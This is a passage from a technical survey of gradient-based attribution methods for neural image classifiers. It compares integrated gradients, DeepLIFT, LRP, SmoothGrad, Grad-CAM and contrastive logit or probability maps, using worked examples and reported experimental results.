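| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | A | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | B | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | A or B | 1.5 | −0.5 |

DeepLIFT averages slopes separately at each ReLU, so its result depends on where the ReLUs are. Network A subtracts 1 after the first ReLU on x1, and network B subtracts it before. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could produce either network for reasons unrelated to the function, such as different random starting weights.

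They also claimed that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Their argument drew on economics, where the same formula divides the cost of a joint project among its users. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that integrated gradients are unique under other sets of axioms. One of their results adds the condition that attributions not depend on the scale or zero point used to measure an input.

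These proofs show that integrated gradients divide the difference in score consistently, but not that the difference from a black image is the right thing to explain. The user still has to choose the reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which should be stated alongside the heatmap.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

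Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also works backwards from the score. It treats the score as an amount of "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer. A unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units below it in proportion to what each one added to its input. If a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij its weight into unit j, and b_j the constant that unit j adds, the basic rule is

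R_i = sum over j of [a_i·w_ij / (sum over i′ of a_i′·w_i′j + b_j)] · R_j

Implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value near zero.

This seems to avoid derivatives, but Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that in a ReLU network the rule gives the same result as gradient times input. The denominator is the total input to unit j. For an active ReLU this equals its activation a_j, so dividing both sides of the rule by a_i gives

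R_i/a_i = sum over active j of w_ij · (R_j/a_j)

Backpropagation uses the same rule to pass a derivative down a ReLU network. The ratio R/a and the derivative both start at 1 for the score, so they are equal at every layer. The relevance of a pixel is therefore its value multiplied by the derivative. An inactive ReLU has an activation of 0 and receives no relevance, just as it passes no gradient.

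The simplest form of LRP therefore fails on the two-input network. The output is 1 − h and h is 0, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none passes through h to the inputs.

| Method | i1 | i2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

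In ReLU networks, the basic LRP rule does not take large steps to avoid flat regions, although Sundararajan and colleagues grouped LRP with DeepLIFT in 2017 as a method that does. But other LRP rules divide relevance differently.

Saturation depends more on the constants than these examples suggest. In a network of ReLUs and weighted sums without constants, doubling every pixel doubles every activation, including the logit. The logit therefore rises in a straight line as the photograph fades in from black, and the gradient is the same at every brightness above zero. Gradient times input then equals integrated gradients with a black reference. The logit can flatten along this path only if the network has constants or another operation that breaks the proportionality, such as rescaling the activations inside the network.

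### How common saturation is

The first doubts about how widely the problem applies came from one of the papers that proposed a solution. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 99.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used each attribution method to choose pixels whose removal should turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They erased up to 157 pixels (20 per cent of the image) with the largest positive differences and measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits on 1,000 images.

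Integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient times input. If saturation had hidden important strokes, averaging the gradient along the path from black to the full image should have found better pixels to erase. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and jumps in the gradient are not common on MNIST. Integrating over five intervals worked about as well as integrating over ten, which suggests that the gradient changed little along the path.

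DeepLIFT performed best in the same test, but only with RevealCancel. Using the Rescale rule on some layers instead made its results worse. Since the Rescale rule already deals with saturation, DeepLIFT's advantage on MNIST must have come from something else.

Other networks fall between MNIST and Inception. Sundararajan and colleagues scaled up the inputs of a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. Its probabilities flattened only over the last tenth of the range. In the language model that predicted "than", most curves varied in the middle of the range and levelled off near full strength.

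Miglani and colleagues made the largest measurement on photographs, using 2,500 ImageNet images and a grey reference. They tracked the logit of the labelled class and recorded how far along the path it first reached a given share of its total rise.

| Network | 90% of the rise | 99% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 0.493 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 0.606 |
| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 0.759 |

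These averages, given as fractions of the path, confirm that logits flatten in several convolutional networks, though less in VGG-19 than in Inception-v3. The flat stretches are also a problem for integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along the whole path, including those stretches.

The three networks date from 2014 and 2015, and neither Miglani and colleagues nor Sundararajan and colleagues tested a vision transformer. Scaling curves could be harder to interpret for transformers because they repeatedly rescale their internal activations. This rescaling can cancel much of a change in brightness and flatten the curve without saturating any single pixel.

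Evidence from transformers is indirect, since it comes from comparing attribution methods instead of measuring how flat the score is. *LibraGrad* (2024) tested attributions for vision transformers on four image collections. In one comparison, integrated gradients averaged 56.5 and gradient times input 57.2, on a scale where a random map scored 49.9. This resembles the MNIST result, but it is weaker evidence that saturation is rare, because integrated gradients might recover some hidden features and lose the benefit by picking up noise along the path.

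*GrAInS* (2025) reached a more favourable result on language models and models that combine language with images. It used attributions to find influential tokens, the pieces into which these models divide their input, and found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. It cites saturation as a weakness of plain gradients but does not measure it. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models through the concepts they detect, also gives saturation as a reason for integrating gradients. Saturation remains a standard justification for these methods, even where nobody has checked how saturated the network is.

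On a current ResNet-50, the benefit of integrated gradients looks modest. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, measured how much of each map's positive attribution fell inside the object's outline on 879 ImageNet photographs. The share was 48.8 per cent for the plain gradient and 51.8 per cent for integrated gradients, with overlapping margins of error. Integrated gradients also did better than the plain gradient in tests that removed and restored pixels. SmoothGrad, which uses no reference input, reached 56.7 per cent inside the outline, so on this measure erratic gradients were a bigger problem than saturated ones.

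## The view that the gradient fluctuates too much to be read at one point

SmoothGrad's lead in that comparison suits the view of Smilkov and colleagues that the derivative at one exact image is largely an accident.

### Why the derivative jumps

At any given image, each ReLU in a network is either on or off. While no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. The logit is therefore

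S_c(x) = w_P·x + b_P

where P is the pattern of units that are on. The gradient map is w_P everywhere in the region of images that share this pattern. At the border of the region a unit switches, and the weights change abruptly to those of the next pattern. The logit itself does not jump, because a ReLU's output is 0 at the moment it switches.

Shrikumar and colleagues' example of a single ReLU with a constant of −10 has one such border, at x = 10, where gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10. The constant's contribution of −10 offsets this jump, but a saliency map has no pixel for a constant, so its reader sees only the jump.

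Depth can multiply the borders. Two ReLUs are enough to build a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Feeding the output of one tent into another gives two peaks, with slopes of 4 and −4. A chain of ten tents gives 512 peaks, with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. The output stays between 0 and 1, but moving x by 0.001 is enough to reverse the sign of the derivative. A deep network can therefore have a gradient that fluctuates this quickly, though training need not produce such weights.

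Smilkov and colleagues looked for fluctuation in a real classifier by adding one random sample of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and moving in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The two images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the path correctly. Yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed greatly, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the map. The example covers only one pixel in one photograph, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

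### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found a similar effect while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with a single number as input, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 inputs between −2 and 2, spaced 0.016 apart. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which the value at one input doesn't help predict the value at the next.

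Their explanation counts the routes from a unit to the output. The gradient is a sum over these routes, and a route contributes only if every ReLU on it is on. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for each of two inputs, and a quarter are on for both, as if coin flips had decided. Over L layers, a fraction (1/2)^L of the routes is open for one input and (1/4)^L for both. With random weights, the correlation between the two gradients is the ratio of these fractions:

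(1/4)^L / (1/2)^L = 1/2^L

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. If these networks also use batch normalisation, a rescaling of the activations, the correlation shrinks roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also divides what each layer adds by ten.

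The analysis has two limits when applied to saliency maps. Images that look the same probably activate mostly the same units, so the coin-flip assumption does not describe them, although the experiment with closely spaced inputs is still relevant to them. The analysis also covers only networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering.

Evidence on the effect of depth is mixed. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which gradient noise grew with depth. But Mehrpanah and colleagues, who studied ReLU and smoothed networks, found that depth had little effect on how fine-grained the maps of trained networks were. Both findings could hold, because a map's grain is a property of one image, while shattering is a difference between images.

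### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of n copies of the image, each with random noise added to every pixel:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · [M_c(x + ε_1) + ... + M_c(x + ε_n)]

Each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses similar settings, with a σ of 5 to 20 per cent and about 50 copies.

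If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the recommended noise is ten to twenty times as strong as the noise that revealed the fluctuation, and a person can see it. The fluctuation at 0.01 is a reason to average over images that look identical, but it does not by itself justify averaging over images that look different.

The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found that SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, meaning that the bright pixels lay on the object rather than the background. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. They also chose the noise level by eye, so they tuned and judged the method in the same way. They called their explanation a conjecture and acknowledged that the noise might work differently, for example by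 affecting some textures more than others.

Fifty copies give only an estimate of the average, with a random error proportional to 1/√n for n copies. Fifty therefore leave about 14 per cent of the original scatter, and halving that takes 200 copies. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, call such sampling imprecise and propose SmoothDiff, which averages the derivatives of the non-linear units inside the network. They report that it is more than a hundred times faster. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also avoids repeated sampling, by replacing each on-off switch with a gradual one.

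Greater precision may not remove all the speckle. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noise remains even at SmoothGrad's theoretical limit.

### The gradient of a blurred score

With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function. Let the blurred score be the average class score over all noisy versions of the image, where E stands for that average:

S̃_σ(x) = E[S_c(x + ε)]

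A small step in x moves every noisy version by the same step. The rate at which the average score changes is therefore the average of the individual rates:

∂S̃_σ(x)/∂x = E[∂S_c(x + ε)/∂x]

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the conditions for this identity, mainly that the gradient must not grow too fast as the input grows. The logit of a ReLU network meets them because it has finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient takes only finitely many values. The gradient's jumps at the borders between pieces don't affect the identity, because random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a border.

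For the ReLU with a constant of −10, noise with a standard deviation of 1 smooths the corner. The derivative becomes 0.496 instead of 0 at 9.99, and 0.504 instead of 1 at 10.01. This removes the jump, but at 10.01 the smoothed derivative times the input is still about 5, while the output is 0.01.

The identity holds only if the average keeps the signs of the derivatives. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +2 for half the noisy copies and −2 for the rest. The signed average is 0, the slope of the blurred score. The average of the absolute values is 2, which is not the slope of any blurred score. Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad with signs, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it without them.

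SmoothGrad explains the blurred score, so its map can differ from a correct map of the original score. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original faithfully. The raw gradient is the better choice for finding out what a tiny change to this exact image would do. The blurred score is a reasonable substitute for studying larger changes, provided that the map's caption gives the noise level.

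Blurring can also make maps more stable, apart from changing how they look. Raw gradient maps vary with the random choices made in training and with the sample of images used. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, analyse how smoothing affects this instability and how it reduces fidelity to the original map. A steeply changing gradient also makes maps easier to manipulate. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* describes attacks that give nearby inputs very different maps, and identifies limits on the gradient's rate of change that make maps robust.

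### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, deny that SmoothGrad smooths anything. They expand the average gradient in powers of the noise level. For a single pixel, with M for the derivative of the score and primes for further derivatives, the expansion is

E[M(x + ε)] = M(x) + (σ²/2)·M″(x) + (σ⁴/8)·M⁗(x) + ...

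Seo and colleagues find that this sum contains the ordinary gradient, followed by higher derivatives, but no term that corresponds to smoothing. They conclude that SmoothGrad adds higher derivatives to the map rather than smoothing the gradient.

A simple case shows why this does not follow. Let the derivative be a wave, M(x) = sin(ωx), where a larger ω means faster oscillation. Differentiating it twice multiplies it by −ω², so the series becomes

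(1 − σ²ω²/2 + σ⁴ω⁴/8 − ...) · sin(ωx) = exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωx)

A slow wave with σω = 0.1 keeps 99.5 per cent of its height, and a fast one with σω = 3 keeps 1 per cent. Smoothing means removing fast waves while keeping slow ones. All the higher terms together produce this effect, so no single term represents it.

Their other claim concerns VarGrad, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but maps the variance of each derivative instead of its average:

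VarGrad(x) = E[M(x + ε)²] − (E[M(x + ε)])²

Seo and colleagues call VarGrad independent of the gradient, because its series contains only higher derivatives, beginning with σ²·M′(x)². This is true in the narrow sense that adding the same amount to a pixel's derivative at every image leaves the variance unchanged. But VarGrad is computed entirely from gradients, so it does depend on the gradient over the neighbourhood. It marks pixels whose derivative is unstable, which is a different property from importance. In a linear model, for example, the derivatives never vary, so VarGrad is 0 for every pixel, and the two investments that returned 1.05 and 10 dollars per dollar would look equally unimportant.

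The series also fails for ReLU networks. Seo and colleagues' theorem on SmoothGrad requires a score with at least four continuous derivatives, and the score of a ReLU network does not have even one. Inside a linear piece, all the higher derivatives are 0, so the series predicts that noise changes nothing. For the ReLU with a constant of −10, at x = 10.01 and with noise of 1, the prediction is far off:

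| Quantity | Series | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed derivative | 1 | 0.504 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0.25 |

Seo and colleagues concede in a footnote that most modern networks are smooth only in pieces, but argue that networks can closely approximate any smooth function. However, two functions can have close values and very different slopes. For example, a zigzag with teeth 0.001 high and slopes of 1 and −1 is never more than 0.001 from a flat line, yet its slope is never 0. Applying a softmax, as they assume, does not remove the corners either. In a network with smooth units, the terms of the series exist, but they say that computing them is intractable, so they offer no numerical check.

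### Saturation survives smoothing

Averaging over noise helps with saturation only if the noise is strong enough to carry the image off the plateau. In the two-input network with output min(1, i1 + i2), both derivatives are 1 while the sum of the inputs is below 1, and 0 once it is above. At i1 = i2 = 1 the sum is 2. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each input gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√2, so the smoothed derivative is the probability that the sum falls below 1:

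E[∂y/∂i1] = Φ(−1/(σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

| Noise per input (σ) | Smoothed derivative |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 |

If inputs run from 0 to 1, the top of the recommended noise range is σ = 0.2. At that level, only about 1 per cent of runs of 50 noisy copies include any copy with a nonzero derivative, and in the rest the map is as blank as before. The derivative becomes substantial only when the noise is as large as the difference between the feature being present and absent.

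This can be worse in photographs. If a feature's strength is the average of 100 pixels, independent noise of 0.2 on each pixel changes it by only about 0.02, because most of the noise cancels. Integrated gradients instead move all the pixels together. Smilkov and colleagues also applied their averaging to integrated gradients and found that those maps became more coherent too, so the two methods can be combined.

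### What the noise level selects

The wave example also shows how much depends on σ. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe a score as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how fast the score oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the pattern on the map looks. Differentiating a wave of frequency ω multiplies its height by ω, so the raw gradient exaggerates fast waves. Gaussian noise then multiplies the height by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which suppresses them. The combined factor is

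ω · exp(−σ²ω²/2)

This factor is largest at ω = 1/σ and small for much slower or faster waves. SmoothGrad therefore gives the most weight to a band of frequencies around 1/σ, and changing σ moves the band.

Moving it can reverse a map's ranking. Consider the score

S = 0.1·sin(20·x1) + sin(x2)

at x1 = x2 = 0. The first pixel can shift the score by at most 0.1 in either direction, and the second by 1. Without noise their derivatives are 2 and 1, so the first pixel is brighter. With noise of 0.1 the smoothed derivatives are 0.27 and 0.995, and the second is brighter. Neither map contains an error. The first ranks pixels by the effect of a minute change, the second by their average slope over a wider neighbourhood. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that such contradictions can occur in SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages the squares of the derivatives.

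They offer two ways to avoid an arbitrary choice of σ. One selects the noise level whose band best matches the frequencies in the network's score. They call this level optimal only in the sense that it extracts the most information, which people may or may not find relevant. The other, SpectralLens, averages the squared derivatives over many noise levels, which takes more computation.

They prefer squares because signed derivatives can cancel. But the average square has two parts:

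E[M²] = (E[M])² + VarGrad

If a pixel's derivative flips between +2 and −2, averaging the squared derivatives gives 4, although the blurred score is flat in that direction. If the fluctuation is meaningless noise, squaring brings back the noise that averaging had removed.

### Smoother networks

If the network itself is smoothed, its raw gradient describes the function that makes the predictions, not a substitute for it. Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison of activations favours this approach. SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency of the ReLU network's maps to 0.286, but the smoothed network's raw maps averaged 0.202, and applying SmoothGrad to them changed that by only about 0.005. The smoothed network's raw gradient was therefore less speckled than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map.

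Restricting sharp changes lowered the networks' accuracy when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained them to the end. In the main comparison, they had stopped training early so that all the networks performed alike, at 60 per cent accuracy on the photographs. A smoother network also does not help someone who has to explain a ReLU network already in use.

Adding noise during training is another option, but the evidence on it conflicts. Smilkov and colleagues saw cleaner maps on handwritten digits and on photographs, and the maps improved further when they also used SmoothGrad. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the noise had a negligible effect on the maps' fine detail, but did not publish the results.

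Sharp corners in the activation function explain less of the fluctuation in vision transformers. Many of these networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the theory predicts less speckle than with ReLU. But when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one transformer with each, the average frequency was higher with GELU (0.248) than with ReLU (0.239). They suggest that the design of the transformer matters more than the activation. SmoothGrad also barely lowered the frequency of a standard vision transformer's maps, from 0.222 to 0.221. Yet in Nishankar and colleagues' comparison, it helped a model of that type more than it helped ResNet-50, so averaging can evidently move brightness towards the object without making the map much less fine-grained.

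## The view that a single class score is the wrong thing to explain

Averaging over noise removes a score's rapid fluctuations but not its slow changes, so slow changes appear in the SmoothGrad map even when they have nothing to do with the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a single logit can contain any amount of this irrelevant variation, because a network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. The remedy is to differentiate another score, since a better way of differentiating the logit would not fix the problem.

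### Adding the same function to every logit

Let g be any function that turns an image into a number, such as the image's average brightness. Add its value to every logit:

z̃_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x)

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, and exp(z_c + g) equals exp(g)·exp(z_c). The factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

p̃_c = exp(g)·exp(z_c) / (exp(g)·exp(z_1) + ... + exp(g)·exp(z_C)) = p_c

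This holds for every image, so the new network assigns the same probabilities as the old one and has the same training loss. But the gradient of every logit is different:

∂z̃_c/∂x = ∂z_c/∂x + ∂g/∂x

Because g can be any function, its gradient can add any pattern to the map. For example, if v is a picture of a teapot, g(x) = v·x adds a teapot to the gradient map of every class on every photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, and advise practitioners to avoid maps based on them. They list SmoothGrad and an earlier method of their own among the work that relies on such gradients.

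The log-odds between two classes do not have this problem, because g drops out:

z̃_A − z̃_B = (z_A + g) − (z_B + g) = z_A − z_B

These differences also settle which class the network ranks first, so a network's decision is as immune to g as its probabilities are.

### What the gradient of a probability compares

When the logit of class c rises, p_c rises at the rate p_c(1 − p_c). When the logit of another class k rises, p_c falls at the rate p_c·p_k. The chain rule combines these effects:

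∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c)·∂z_c/∂x − [sum over k ≠ c of p_c·p_k·∂z_k/∂x]

The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p_c, so we can divide the first term among them:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · [sum over k ≠ c of p_k·(∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_k/∂x)]

Each difference in round brackets is the gradient of the log-odds between class c and one rival. The gradient of a probability therefore compares c with all its rivals and gives more weight to the more probable ones. Its drawback is that the whole gradient nearly vanishes when p_c is close to 1, as with the reflex camera.

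A network with two classes and three features makes the difference concrete:

z_A = 2a + 3c

z_B = b + 3c

Suppose A and B are two breeds of dog. Feature a is typical of breed A, b is typical of breed B, and c is fur, which raises both logits equally. When all three features equal 1, the logits are 5 and 4, and p_A is about 0.731. When a rises to 5, p_A is about 0.9999.

| Score | Gradient over (a, b, c) at a = 1 | Gradient over (a, b, c) at a = 5 |
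|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | (2, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 3) |
| Probability of A | (0.393, −0.197, 0) | (0.00025, −0.00012, 0) |
| Log of the probability of A | (0.538, −0.269, 0) | (0.00025, −0.00012, 0) |
| Log-odds of A against B | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

The logit for A has its largest gradient for fur, although fur does not affect either probability. Its gradient for b is zero, although b is the only feature that favours B over A. The other three scores have a zero gradient for fur and a negative one for b. If we add 10b to both logits, the logit gradient for A becomes (2, 10, 3), so the feature typical of B becomes the brightest part of the map for A. The other rows of the table do not change.

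Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit so that a class could not score well merely because other classes scored badly. This is sensible when generating an image typical of a class. But a classifier decides by comparing classes, so evidence against the other classes helps a class as much as evidence for it.

### Grad-CAM and the altered network

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, also uses logits. It stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The output of such a layer consists of channels, each of them a coarse grid of activations that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every activation in a channel and averages these derivatives to get the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids:

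E_c = w_1·A_1 + w_2·A_2 + ...

Here A_i is the grid of channel i and w_i is its weight. Finally, Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0 and enlarges the result to the image's size, which gives a soft bright patch instead of speckle.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried the shift on a real network. They summed the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer of VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and added 10 times this sum to every logit. The altered network gave the same probabilities as the original, but its logit-based Grad-CAM maps highlighted the upper left corner, whether they were supposed to locate a soccer ball, a maze of lines on the grass or, in another photograph, a dog. Maps based on the probabilities did not change.

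The position of the bright area is surprising. Grad-CAM averages derivatives over the grid, so the added term should raise every channel's weight equally and brighten all the places with strong activations. Still, the maps changed while the network's output stayed the same.

Lerma and Lucas worry that someone with access to a model repository could alter a network like this without anyone noticing. They also find it conceivable that the problem arises by accident, because the training loss is the same with and without the shared term. But this also means that training does not push a network towards such a term. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit z_c is

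∂L/∂z_c = p_c − t_c

where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the p_c and the t_c sum to 1, so these derivatives add up to 0 over the classes. Suppose the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activations below it. A step of ordinary gradient descent then changes the weights of the different classes by amounts that cancel, and the average weights stay where the random start put them. With 200 classes and independent random starts, the average weight vector is only about 1/√200, or 7 per cent, as long as that of a single class. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. The cancellation is not exact for training methods that rescale the step for each weight separately.

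So a large term common to all logits is possible but unlikely unless someone adds it deliberately. Srinivas and Fleuret find that logit gradients look orderly in ordinary networks, and suggest that the logits act as an implicit model of the data. Features shared by a few similar classes are a more realistic concern, because training is likely to produce them. Fur, for example, helps to separate dogs from cars even if it does not separate one breed from another.

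Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives an example with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit-based Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" highlighted the boxer, and the probability-based map did not. Cai proves that the two kinds of map obey the same formula as the two kinds of gradient:

E_c (probability) = p_c · [sum over k ≠ c of p_k·(E_c − E_k)]

The maps on the right are logit-based. The formula follows from the softmax derivative because Grad-CAM only averages the derivatives and multiplies them by fixed activations, which it can do separately for each term of the sum. The formula holds before Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0. If the boxer is bright in both the tiger cat's map and its own map, the subtraction can remove it.

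### When the network is almost certain

In another paper, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue for probabilities in general. For a correctly classified image, the training loss is L = −log p_c, so

∂L/∂x = −(1/p_c)·∂p_c/∂x

The gradient of a single probability therefore captures the whole effect of a pixel on the loss, whereas with logits one needs the gradients of all of them. Lerma and Lucas also answer the objection that logits are the network's real output and probabilities just a convenient way to display it. If so, they argue, the loss should compare the logits with target logits. In practice, even the loss function called "softmax cross entropy with logits" applies softmax first and compares probabilities.

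Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the gradient at a single image and can fail when that gradient vanishes. Integrated gradients are less vulnerable to this because they also use gradients from parts of the path where the network is less certain. Lerma and Lucas think integrated gradients have to use probabilities, since two networks with the same probabilities but different logits would otherwise get different attributions.

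That argument assumes the probability is the output. If the logit is the output, the two networks compute different functions, and implementation invariance does not require their attributions to match. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) describes integrated gradients as using the logit.

Cai applied Grad-CAM to a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognised with a probability greater than 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map highlighted the animal when computed from the logit but not when computed from the probability. Rescaling normally undoes the dimming that softmax causes, so the failure may come from rounding. Networks often run with about seven significant digits, too few to distinguish this probability from 1. The computer then evaluates 1 − p_c as 0, and no rescaling can recover the lost pattern.

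Cai's solution, called ReST, is to differentiate the sum of the logit and the log of the probability:

ReST = z_c + log p_c

This keeps the map from vanishing, but it brings back the problem that probabilities had solved. In the two-breed example, the ReST gradient at a = 1 is (2, 0, 3) + (0.538, −0.269, 0), or about (2.54, −0.27, 3), so fur again ranks first. Adding g to every logit also adds g to ReST. As p_c approaches 1, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the gradient of the plain logit.

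One can avoid both problems by using the log of the odds of class c against all other classes together:

log(p_c/(1 − p_c)) = z_c − log[sum over k ≠ c of exp(z_k)]

Its gradient is

∂z_c/∂x − [sum over k ≠ c of α_k·∂z_k/∂x], with α_k = exp(z_k) / [sum over j ≠ c of exp(z_j)]

The weights α_k come from a softmax over the rival classes alone. They add up to 1 however confident the network is, so the comparison does not shrink as confidence grows. At any single image, the gradient of the probability is p_c(1 − p_c) times this gradient, so the two are proportional. In the example, this gradient is (2, −1, 0) for every value of a.

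### Choosing the rivals

Wang and Wang (2022) propose the same formula in *Why Not Other Classes?*, calling it "weighted contrast". They argue that a map for one class cannot isolate what distinguishes that class, since features that matter for it may matter for others too, and that it is better to ask why the network predicted this class rather than another. The formula can be applied to gradients, Grad-CAM maps and other attributions.

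Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the work and compared weighted contrast with two simpler versions.

| Contrast | What it subtracts from the map of class c |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average map of the other classes |
| Max | The map of the strongest rival |
| Weighted | The average map of the other classes, weighted by α_k |

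All three are unaffected by g, but they remove different things. Mean contrast is closely related to an adjustment that Shrikumar and colleagues recommend for DeepLIFT. They prefer to explain logits, but recognise that softmax compares all the classes and a single logit does not. To correct for this, they subtract a pixel's mean contribution over all n classes:

C′(x, c) = C(x, c) − (1/n)·[C(x, 1) + ... + C(x, n)]

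They justify this by noting that subtracting the same value from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the two-breed example, with a reference input of 0, the three features contribute 2, 0 and 3 to A, and 0, 1 and 3 to B. Their mean contributions across the two breeds are 1, 0.5 and 3, so the adjusted contributions to A are 1, −0.5 and 0. These are half of each feature's contribution to the log-odds. Fur gets 0 because it contributes equally to both breeds.

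The adjustment has little effect if most classes lack the shared feature. Suppose the network has 998 other classes, such as cars and buildings, whose logits do not depend on a, b or c. The mean contribution of fur is then 6/1,000, and subtracting it leaves 2.994 of the original 3. Fur is again the top feature, although the network may be choosing only between the two breeds. Max contrast would remove fur completely by subtracting the map of breed B.

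Eriksson and colleagues saw something similar with a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish 200 species of birds. Grad-CAM maps with mean contrast looked almost the same as the ordinary ones, even though the subtraction might be expected to remove a good deal when all the classes are birds. The small difference fits the argument that the logits have little in common after training.

Weighted contrast changed the maps much more. Eriksson and colleagues looked at images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two species differed only in strength, while the weighted maps were almost complementary, so areas that counted for one species counted against the other. The formula predicts this when two classes share most of the probability.

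The reproduction confirmed the main results of Wang and Wang but did not match their heatmaps, which had much smaller negative areas. Eriksson and colleagues also point out that the original tests measured success by the class probability, which favours maps derived from that probability.

On images with one dominant class, weighted and ordinary maps looked the same. The second most likely class was often about as improbable as the third, so the weights α_k were spread over many rivals whose maps largely cancelled. The choice between a logit and a contrast therefore matters most when a few classes share most of the probability. Such images may be a minority, since the networks in *ADS-C* typically gave one class nearly all the probability. The choice could still matter on an image with one dominant class if one rival is much more probable than the others.

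Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern in a vision transformer trained on photographs of food. Most of its Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the image, so they switched to a method that follows the transformer's attention, its mechanism for passing information between patches. For a photograph that the network classed as either pad thai or rice, the maps marked the noodles for the first class and the rice for the second, and the contrastive version added detail. For a photograph where one class dominated, the contrastive map resembled the ordinary one.

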